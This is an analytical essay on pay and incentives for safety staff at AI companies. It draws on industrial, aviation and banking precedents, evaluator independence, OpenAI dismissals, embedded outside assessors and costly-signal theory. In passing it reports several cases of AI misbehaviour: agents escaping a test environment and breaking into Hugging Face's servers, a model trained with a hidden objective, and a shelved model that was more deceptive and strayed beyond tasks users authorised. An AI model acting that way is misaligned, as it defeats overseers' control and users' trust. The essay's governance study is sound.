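The pay committee had been stricter before. In 2008 it cancelled the safety part of the bonus because workers had died, and in 2009, after deaths in four regions, it cancelled the executives' entire bonus. A board can correct a formula's worst results by overriding it, but nobody could have predicted from those decisions that the deadliest accident of the three years would cost executives less than the deaths of 2009.

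The letter contains no evidence that the bonus influenced any decision on the rig, so it would be wrong to blame the bonus for the blowout. The clearer failure is in how drilling companies measured safety. Five years after Texas City, they still largely lacked measures specific to blowout risk. Hopkins called for such measures in *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, a working paper for the federal inquiry.

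### Paying for precautions and reports

Despite such cases, Hopkins and a fellow sociologist, Sarah Maslen, conclude in *Do incentives work?* that a company that pays bonuses for financial results should also pay them for preventing major accidents. Otherwise, the financial bonuses create the multitask problem. Maslen and Hopkins studied bonuses at 11 oil, gas, chemical and mining companies. They report that senior managers disliked the idea that money might affect their safety decisions, but that it affected their priorities anyway, partly because a bonus is also a form of approval and recognition.

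This research relied on interviews, observation and company documents. It is good evidence of how managers think about bonuses, but it can't show how many accidents a better scheme would prevent.

Hopkins and Maslen's *Risky Rewards* (2015) extends the study to the design of bonuses. Its alternatives to rewarding low accident counts include bonuses for reporting trouble and for completing precautions. A refinery might pay a manager for testing its pressure-relief valves on schedule or for investigating small leaks. Reporting a leak would then help a team earn its bonus rather than lose it.

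But people can manipulate these measures too. A team can report trivial faults, or inspect 50 valves carelessly when it should have inspected 20 well. Hopkins warned in 2009 that people will trade quality for quantity "in good conscience". The remedy is to check a sample of the work, which takes expert time and makes the bonus less automatic.

In *Should health and safety performance be incentivised by a bonus?* (2021), a review of the book, the recruitment firm Irwin and Colton picks out two further difficulties. Middle managers often feel they have almost no influence over the safety record of a global company, so a bonus based on that record does little to change their behaviour. Major accidents also take longer to develop than the year over which companies usually calculate bonuses. The book discusses holding back part of senior managers' bonuses for several years, but the reviewer doubts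 this is workable.

In the review's most useful case, a company added a safety element to the bonuses of its finance and commercial managers, whose bonuses did not usually include one. They began to pay close attention to safety, and other staff noticed. One participant said that "if a finance person says that safety comes first, people believe it", because finance controls the money. This is a single anecdote, but it fits Texas City, where people far from the equipment had cut the spending.

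Small, immediate awards are another option. SHP (2022), a health and safety magazine, describes a company that reformed its bonuses but kept a scheme that recognised conduct in line with its values, with awards ranging from a thank-you to shop vouchers. The company also encouraged staff to raise concerns confidentially. SHP presents this as proof that reform is possible, not as evidence that it reduced accidents.

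### Microsoft and Boeing

Microsoft changed its pay rules after hackers linked to China read the emails of senior American officials through its online email service in 2023. A federal review board concluded the next year that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans. That summer it made security part of every employee's performance review.

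Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the company's security failures. He received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have got, but his total pay still rose to about $79 million, mostly because of stock awards.

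Microsoft's progress reports mainly describe completed precautions. The September 2024 report listed 730,000 unused applications removed and work equivalent to 34,000 full-time engineers. Removing an unused application closes a possible way in for attackers, so paying for precautions like this is better than paying for a year without a known breach, which would reward a company for failing to notice one. But it is unclear how much safer customers became. In July 2025 attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations after an earlier fix had proved incomplete. One attack doesn't prove the pay rules failed, because the software predates them and nobody can count the attacks that didn't succeed.

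According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities concerning a new flight-control system for the 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the system had worked well in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in ways that pilots weren't told about. Fatal crashes followed, and airlines had to ground the aircraft for well over a year.

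In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. Two months later Boeing changed its annual bonus plan so that safety and quality would determine 60% of the award in the commercial aircraft division. Previously, financial results had determined 75%, and safety and quality had shared the rest with other operational goals.

Production appears to have improved since then. In October 2025 the US aviation regulator allowed Boeing to build 42 of the aircraft a month, up from the limit of 38 that it had imposed after the blowout. However, the regulator had also increased its inspections and Boeing had replaced its chief executive, so it is unclear how much the bonus plan contributed. Boeing can track its progress more easily than an oil refinery can, because manufacturing defects are common. Inspectors can find missing parts and badly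 drilled holes every week, so managers can learn whether quality is improving without waiting for a crash.

### What carries over to AI

A frontier AI company is in a worse position than Boeing, because its most serious failures should never happen even once. Suppose a careless company has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. The careless company would have an 82% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years, compared with 98% for the careful one. If a company seemed equally likely to be either at the start, ten years without a catastrophe would raise the chance that it was the careful one to only 55%, so a bonus for avoiding catastrophe would mostly reward luck.

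An AI company that counts smaller failures could repeat BP's mistake. Offensive answers and bad customer advice are the AI equivalent of trips and falls. They happen often enough to count, and a company should reduce them. But having fewer of them wouldn't show that a model was unable to escape human control. Kroll and colleagues make the general point that an absence of problems doesn't prove that safety worked, even though a problem proves that it failed.

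Paying for precautions is harder in AI than in oil refining because researchers don't have a settled list of them. Engineers know what happens when a relief valve sticks and how to test one, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which tests would expose a model that was hiding its intentions. Kroll and colleagues point out that there has been little testing of whether even a widely recommended practice, documenting data and models, makes systems safer. A bonus for completing such documents could produce what they call, borrowing a phrase, "expensive but meaningless rituals". It could also encourage decoupling, in which a company adopts safety procedures for show and makes its decisions as before.

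Some precautions are well enough established that a company can check whether its staff took them, such as restricting access to its models, reporting incidents promptly and making the repairs that an earlier investigation called for. These are ordinary duties, so they should be part of performance reviews rather than grounds for awards. Research into unknown dangers needs expert judgement, because a checklist can only include precautions that somebody has already thought of.

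Kroll and colleagues offer a precedent from the technology industry, though they don't test any pay scheme. In site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running, managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. If a service must be available 99.9% of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once failures have used up this "error budget", engineers can delay new features. Executives can often overrule them, but companies customarily discourage this and require a written review afterwards.

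Error budgets are only a partly convincing precedent. Online services fail often, so engineers can measure reliability and learn from each failure, but an AI company can't budget for catastrophes in the same way. It could still copy the advance commitment by deciding, before it tests a model, which results would delay the release, and by requiring executives to explain any exception in writing. Safety work would then affect the release decision when launch bonuses create the strongest incentive to disregard it.

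Kroll and colleagues criticise AI safety research for concentrating on technical parts such as filters, benchmarks and better-behaved models, when disasters usually arise from whole organisations. They also reject the focus on catastrophes that future AI might cause. Their cases support the first criticism well. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, risk staff ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to higher interest rates, and they responded by changing assumptions in the risk model. Rising rates helped to bring the bank down about two and a half years later. Better technical work wouldn't have helped a bank that responded to warnings this way.

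But good organisation can't replace research either. Engineers could warn against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather because they understood how its seals might fail. Staff at an AI company can't give a similar warning about a deceptive model if they have no way to detect the deception. The company needs to reward people who develop ways to detect deception, and also to change the incentives of those who decide what happens to the findings.

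The example of the finance managers in Hopkins and Maslen's study suggests that AI companies should begin with the equivalent executives, those who allocate chips and set launch dates. Tying part of these executives' pay to safety would influence decisions that a bonus for the safety team can't. Deferring some of that pay for several years should also be easier than the reviewer of *Risky Rewards* expected, because AI companies already pay much of their staff's compensation in equity that vests over time. Even a careless company will probably avoid a catastrophe during those years, so the deferred pay should depend on whether later investigations show that the executives ignored warnings or skipped agreed tests, even if no accident followed.

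## Rewarding people whose findings can delay a product

Executives' pay can be deferred until investigators have judged how they treated warnings, but this works only if somebody gives the warnings. At a frontier AI company, that is mainly the job of risk evaluators. A researcher who invents a better safeguard gives the company something to use and announce, but an evaluator's most useful finding may be that a nearly finished model isn't safe to release. That finding could lower the company's value and embarrass the executives who decide the evaluator's next promotion.

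### Equity as a conflict of interest

Suppose an evaluator holds $4 million of equity and finds a problem that would take three months to fix. If the delay lowers the company's value by 2%, the evaluator loses $80,000. If 1,000 colleagues each hold the same amount, together they lose $80 million. The evaluator is in much the same position as a factory worker whose injury report costs the whole team its bonus.

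The loss may be temporary, and few people would knowingly hide a dangerous flaw for 2% of their shares. Ambiguous evidence is a bigger worry, because a financial stake can change how people interpret it. In an experiment that Linda Babcock and colleagues published in 1995, pairs of students read the same documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and tried to agree on a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. Students who knew their side in advance seem to have read the case in that side's favour, and an evaluator with equity always knows which result would be profitable before looking at the data.

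Equity can also give an evaluator a reason to be careful, since a disaster could destroy the company. Suppose releasing the model now has a probability p of causing a disaster that makes the shares worthless, and the delay would remove this danger. The evaluator's expected loss is then p × $4 million, which is more than $80,000 only if p is above 2%.

The public would want the delay at a much lower risk. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the delay costs its shareholders $20 billion. If the disaster would also do $5 trillion of harm to other people, the delay is worthwhile whenever

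p × $6 trillion > $20 billion

or when p is above about 0.33%. For any risk between 0.33% and 2%, the evaluator's shares favour release and the public interest favours delay. The gap widens if the company would survive the disaster. If its shares would lose only half their value, the evaluator's threshold rises to 4%. For the very worst outcomes, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, cash would probably be as worthless as shares, so equity gives evaluators no extra reason to prevent them.

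### The proposal to pay evaluators in cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed that companies pay risk evaluators in cash. Scholl pointed out that nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a model is safe to build and release, receive much of their pay in equity. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone responsible for warning of danger could lose a great deal of money by doing so. Scholl thought companies could avoid this conflict of interest simply by changing how they pay evaluators, and considered it a far more basic failure than those discussed in early debates about AI safety, which concerned elaborate schemes such as confining an AI that could only answer questions.

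The obvious objection is cost. OpenAI's stock pay averages $1.5 million per employee, so giving 50 evaluators the same amount in cash would cost $75 million a year, which OpenAI could afford. Some people would prefer that no technical employee held equity, so that more of the people who understand the models could judge them without a financial stake. Replacing stock with cash for 1,000 employees would cost $1.5 billion a year. Stock pay also has a cost, because it dilutes existing shareholders, and the company could instead sell the same shares to investors and pay its staff with the proceeds. Still, the sums are a good reason to define the evaluator's job narrowly, which would also make it clearer who is responsible for judging the risks.

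Recruitment is harder because a candidate who expects the shares to triple won't see their present cash value as a fair exchange. The company would lose some able people this way, though they would tend to be those most convinced of its commercial future, and an evaluator doesn't need that conviction. Staff who move between teams are a bigger problem. An engineer who joins the evaluation team after three years of building products keeps the shares from those years, and paying them in cash from then on doesn't reduce the $4 million they already hold. The company would have to buy the shares or help the engineer sell them. It would also need a rule about shares in competitors, which many staff have from earlier jobs.

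The most interesting objection is that equity makes an evaluator's warning more credible. Colleagues may find it easier to accept bad news from someone who gives up $80,000 by recommending a delay and loses money alongside them. Ideally, a release decision would depend on the evidence and on rules set before the test, not on how loyal the evaluator seems, but no company's rules are precise enough to remove judgement, so credibility does matter. The weakness of the objection is that equity also makes evaluators less likely to give a warning at all. Some people who take the objection seriously still favour cash.

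Two other proposals would keep a large reward but change what earns it. In the first, a company would pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then award them a huge prize. This would exclude anyone without savings, and if a delay averts a danger, nobody may ever be able to prove the danger was real. The second, "windfall equity", would pay out only if AI turned out to be both safe and enormously beneficial, but somebody would have to decide when that had happened, possibly decades later.

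Paying evaluators in cash wouldn't be enough to make them independent, because an executive who wants to launch a model could still cut their bonus or block a promotion. Evaluators therefore need a mostly fixed salary, set by someone who isn't responsible for the launch. A fixed salary is also less likely to crowd out their own motivation than a bonus for each finding. The executives who receive the findings usually hold far more stock than the evaluators, and Scholl's proposal doesn't change the executives' incentives unless the company counts them as evaluators too.

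### Pay rules for risk staff in banks

Banks had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Traders earned bonuses on profits that could later turn into losses, and the bonuses of the risk managers who were supposed to restrain them often depended on the same profits. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, issued principles for pay at large financial firms. One is that risk and control staff must be independent, have proper authority, and receive pay that is "independent of the business areas they oversee" and matches the importance of their role.

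Without the last condition, a bank could keep its risk managers independent by paying them a flat salary, but set it so low that the best of them become traders.

The principle doesn't go as far as Scholl's proposal. It separates a risk manager's pay from the results of the desk they supervise, but it doesn't forbid them from owning shares in the bank. That is a reasonable compromise at a bank with dozens of businesses, where rejecting one desk's trade barely affects the share price. But a frontier AI company depends heavily on one family of models, so an evaluator who owns shares in the company has a stake in the next model they are judging. Achieving the bank rule's purpose at an AI company would therefore mean paying evaluators without equity.

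There is little evidence that the rule made banks safer. In the best-known study of risk managers' standing, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score included whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Companies with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses. But the score combined pay with other features, such as the experience of the board's risk committee, and most of the data came from before 2009. A cautious board might also be more likely both to appoint a powerful risk officer and to avoid dangerous loans. The study supports giving risk staff status, but it can't show what effect the pay rule had.

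A laboratory experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of pay. Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper (2015) asked loan officers at Indian banks to assess real loan applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Officers rewarded for approving loans made worse decisions. Officers who gained from good loans and lost from bad ones examined the applications more carefully and approved more profitable loans, though the effect weakened when payment came later.

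Paying evaluators for accuracy is difficult in AI because nobody may ever learn whether a model was deceptive. A company could create cases with known answers. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams asked to find it succeeded. A small part of an evaluator's pay could depend on their results in such exercises, as long as the planted problems resembled real ones.

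The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that a rule can achieve little on its own. American regulators had issued similar guidance on the pay of risk staff in 2010. Yet the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, and the Federal Reserve's review found that it based senior managers' pay on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

### The European code of practice

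The European Union has applied some of the same ideas to AI. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a severe risk that could spread widely.

Measure 8.2 requires a company's management to oversee whether the people responsible for these risks have enough staff, money, information and computing power. It sets no minimum share of computing power for them.

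Measure 8.3 deals with what the Code calls a healthy risk culture. One indicator is that the company gives the staff who assess risks enough independence and sets their incentives to encourage unbiased assessment. Other indicators are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, that managers act on internal reports, and that the company doesn't retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad performance reviews.

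The wording on incentives describes the conflict of interest well but doesn't prescribe a remedy, and it mentions neither equity nor cash. The indicators are examples, so a company could claim a healthy culture without meeting all of them.

The Code is voluntary. Samwald and colleagues describe it as a guide for companies that choose to use it to demonstrate compliance, and add that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. The AI Act's duties and the EU's whistleblower directive, which Measure 8.3 leaves intact, bind companies whether or not they sign. But the directive protects people who report breaches of the law, so it may give little help to an evaluator who thinks a lawful release is reckless.

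The companies' own safety frameworks covered reporting in more detail than pay. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report violations anonymously, promised to protect them from retaliation, and made a named officer responsible for providing sufficient resources. It also ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would stop people raising safety concerns in public. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal group of safety advisers reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, but the chief executive or a chosen delegate made the final decision. Employees could report violations under a separate policy. Neither framework required the company to pay evaluators differently from anyone else.

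### Dismissal as part of the incentive

The risk of dismissal can matter more to an evaluator than a delay's effect on the share price. If the evaluator's $4 million of equity hasn't vested, and they believe that reporting a serious problem carries a 5% chance of dismissal, their expected loss is $200,000, before counting future salary and damage to their reputation. That is two and a half times the $80,000 they would lose through the delay. The belief has this effect even if it is wrong, so how a company treats one evaluator changes the incentives of the others.

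OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in the autumn of 2026 is the most important recent example. In July, the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. It asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of the three dismissed staff worked on the investigation: Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. News of the dismissals broke on 1 October, about a month after METR published its report.

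OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and CBS News quotes it as saying that a "thorough investigation" preceded the dismissals. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It hasn't published the specific violations.

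The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say they never knowingly went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Each of them answers a different accusation:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation as it went along.
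- Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. He says that senior leaders knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

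Twenty Democratic members of Congress took up the case on 29 October, asking what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. This could be a sign of concealment or an ordinary privacy setting.

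The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is accurate, acting on the employees' finding could have prevented the breach, but the launch schedule discouraged the company from doing so.

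The public evidence doesn't settle whether the dismissals were fair. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and safety staff see some of its most dangerous secrets. But even a justified dismissal discourages other staff if they can't tell which conduct led to it. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help honest staff without protecting anyone who broke the rules. A company could also have someone outside the evaluator's chain of command review any dismissal that follows an unwelcome finding, and let the evaluator's equity keep vesting during the review.

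The European code would have limited use in a case like this because its indicator on retaliation concerns information workers give to the authorities, and METR and Redwood Research are private organisations.

David Robinson left OpenAI at about the same time, after three and a half years there, and called its culture "broken" in an essay in The Atlantic. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports Robinson's view that safety controls fail repeatedly across the industry and that AI companies need precautions as strict as those at nuclear power plants. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI had also just held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra,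 because it fell short of safety standards. Some unwelcome findings evidently do reach the people who decide, though a single delay doesn't answer Robinson's criticism about how often controls fail.

### Leaving before equity vests

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. In a post that has had more than 115 million views, he warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) quotes him in *Scoop* as saying he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

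Giving up the equity makes his sincerity easier to believe, although nobody has published how much it was worth. It doesn't make his forecast more accurate. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he has some stake in a competitor, but a warning that AI could end humanity does little to promote OpenAI.

Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of misconduct. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually lead companies to cut corners in overseeing their models. His resignation is evidence of what one insider feared would happen, and shouldn't count as evidence that Anthropic had suppressed a finding.

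*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan. His reply gives a little evidence of how Anthropic responds to disagreement. As a senior employee, he evidently felt able to say this under his own name, but a junior evaluator with a less secure position might not.

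The case also shows how a vesting period gives new employees a strong reason to stay quiet until it ends. Under a six-month wait, someone who resigns a day early loses all their equity. OpenAI dropped its own six-month wait in 2025, so new staff lose less money if they leave on principle, but they also get a stake in the share price sooner. Paying evaluators in cash would avoid both problems.

### Evaluators from outside the company

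Outside evaluators don't hold the company's equity or depend on its managers for promotion. Until recently, they mostly tested models from outside the company, before release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for putting them inside the company, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents, because many risks depend on how a company uses its models internally.

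Both Anthropic and OpenAI now have such arrangements. In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Within an agreed scope for each assessor |
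| Who pays | METR's policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for evaluations | Unclear for the other three |
| Who can redact | Anthropic, narrowly; it can't veto a report | OpenAI, for confidential information; it can also request delays |
| Who can end it | Presumably Anthropic, since the arrangement is voluntary | At least two pilots end on a fixed date unless OpenAI extends them |

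The pilots at OpenAI are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research has six people there for four months to look for models that try to undermine the methods meant to control them or their successors. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

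OpenAI's Altman pledged in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge, but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

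The power to redact matters less if readers know how it was used. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Apollo's staff explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. They could presumably tell readers if OpenAI refused them some records. Delays before publication can also be legitimate. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is normal practice for security flaws. The delay becomes a problem if the company can release the model while the finding is still secret.

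Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. An assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the company, much like an employee who hopes for promotion. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, and Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, invested in Goodfire, a commercial start-up, in 2025. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an outside evaluator comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this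 system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

AI companies could pay into a similar fund and let an independent body assign the assessors. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because nobody has an instrument that detects deception as reliably as a meter measures smoke. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much the source of the money mattered.

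Outside evaluators still need a company's staff to tell them which systems matter, which tests failed and which records to ask for. METR's investigation at OpenAI relied on a technical contact who then lost his job and said the reason was how he had talked to METR. If employees conclude that helping evaluators is dangerous, evaluators will learn less, even with complete independence and generous access.

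## Whether rewards make a company's safety claims more believable

Regulators, investors and customers see mainly what an AI company chooses to show them, and they may take its rewards for safety research as evidence that it is sincere about safety. That evidence is weaker the more likely an insincere company would be to offer the same rewards.

### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory behind this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can't tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring, but they can see how much education each has. An able worker produces 2 for the employer and a less able one produces 1. Each unit of education costs the less able worker 1 in money and effort, and the able worker half as much. Spence assumes that education teaches nobody anything useful.

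Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The able worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1, which is worthwhile. The less able worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, and doesn't. Employers can therefore identify the able workers by their education, even though it adds nothing to their skills. If employers asked for only 0.8 units, both kinds of worker would get them, and employers couldn't tell them apart.

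A costly signal is an act that is convincing because an insincere actor would lose more than it gained by doing it. Delaying a model's release can be one. Suppose a delay costs a company $10 billion in sales and earns it public trust worth $4 billion. An insincere company would lose $6 billion overall, but a sincere one that values the lower risk of disaster at $8 billion would come out $2 billion ahead. If generous pay for a safety team costs $50 million and brings trust worth $100 million, both companies will offer it, so the pay doesn't show which one is sincere.

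Companies don't sort themselves this neatly, so outsiders have to think in probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of sincere companies that would do it ÷ share of insincere companies that would do it)

The table starts from even odds. Its percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often sincere and insincere companies do these things.

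| What outsiders see | Sincere companies | Insincere companies | Belief that the company is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rewards safety staff | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| It doesn't reward them | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| It delays a valuable release over safety | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| It doesn't delay | 60% | 95% | 39% |

Rewarding safety staff does little to make a company's safety claims more believable, because most insincere companies would do it too. They need safety researchers to make products that work and to satisfy regulators. So a company known to pay its safety researchers badly would lose a lot of credibility, more than a company would gain by paying them as well as its other researchers.

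Rewards also add little to stronger evidence. If delaying a release and rewarding safety staff are independent, a company that does both reaches 91%, only two percentage points more than with the delay alone.

### Three tests for a reward

Rewarding safety research makes a company's safety claims more believable only if outsiders can see the reward. The reward also has to be expensive enough to deter an insincere company, and hard enough to reverse that the company can't quietly withdraw it after being praised.

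| Reward | Can outsiders see it? | Is it expensive? | Is it hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards | If the company announces them | Usually not | No; nothing obliges the company to repeat them |
| Pay | Rarely, except for top executives | Yes, but competitors' offers force much of the spending | Partly; a company can't easily take back vested equity |
| Published research | Yes, but not the papers held back | Sometimes, if it helps competitors or embarrasses the company | A paper is permanent, but the next one can stay secret |
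| Share of computing power | Almost never | Very | No; executives can reassign chips at any time |
| Authority over releases | The rules, where published; seldom their use | Only when someone uses it | It depends on who can change the rules |

**Awards** do the least to make a company's safety claims believable, because most cost little. OpenAI's special award of 2025 was expensive, but Altman said it was a response to what competitors were paying. A company that was insincere about safety would have had the same reason to pay it if it faced the same competitors.

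**Pay** has a similar weakness, and outsiders can rarely compare what safety and capabilities researchers earn. Executive pay is more promising because listed companies have to disclose it. A contract that withholds a chief executive's stock if the company skips agreed safety tests would be visible, expensive for the executive and awkward to cancel.

Whether published research makes a company's safety claims more believable depends on what the research reveals. Work on human feedback shows customers that the product has improved, so even an insincere company would gladly publish it. The same company would rather hide evidence that its own model deceives people. Rewarding staff for publishing such evidence is therefore a better sign of sincerity than rewarding them for the number of safety papers they publish.

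**Computing power** is the largest expense. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). One per cent of that is $50 million, enough to cover a year of OpenAI's average stock pay for 33 people. But the only public figure for safety's share of computing is Anthropic's own estimate of 6% for one week in July. A figure published every quarter and checked by an outsider would be much more convincing. OpenAI's earlier pledge of computing to its Superalignment team had no outside check.

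Authority over releases costs a company nothing until somebody uses it to stop a profitable one. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that boards check who can impose a pause, whether the company has the money to sustain it, and what happens to managers who go around the rules. Sharma also suggests asking the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. Modeling the delay is a good way to find out whether a safety team's authority is real, because a team will probably never use a veto that could bankrupt the company.

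The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, illustrates that this authority is often weak or unclear. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its safety advisers. It couldn't determine which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' consent.

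### Delays to training and releases

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

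This is better evidence than any reward for staff, partly because informed people didn't expect it, and a surprising act should change people's minds more than an expected one. A month earlier, Mowshowitz, a well-informed critic, had concluded from the share prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

It is less clear how costly the pause in training was. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic can keep selling its existing models. It could also afford to wait, since Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the share sale. The pause on general releases may well cost more in lost sales than the pause in training, because it keeps finished products from customers.

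The AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. This estimate measures the delay's effect on safety, but a delay can show sincerity without making the world much safer, just as education in Spence's model is a perfect signal but otherwise useless. However, if the delay hardly slows Anthropic's progress, it probably hasn't reduced the company's lead much either, so an insincere company could have accepted it too.

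The timing further reduced what the delay could cost Anthropic. Its share sale had closed ten days earlier, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The delay could no longer reduce that sum, but it could still reduce the co-founders' wealth. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each holds between 231 and 244 million shares. A 1% fall from the offering price would therefore cost each of them roughly $200 million on paper. If they keep their pledge to give away 80%, about $40 million of that would be their own loss and charities would bear the rest.

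OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was much closer to customers and was planned for October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

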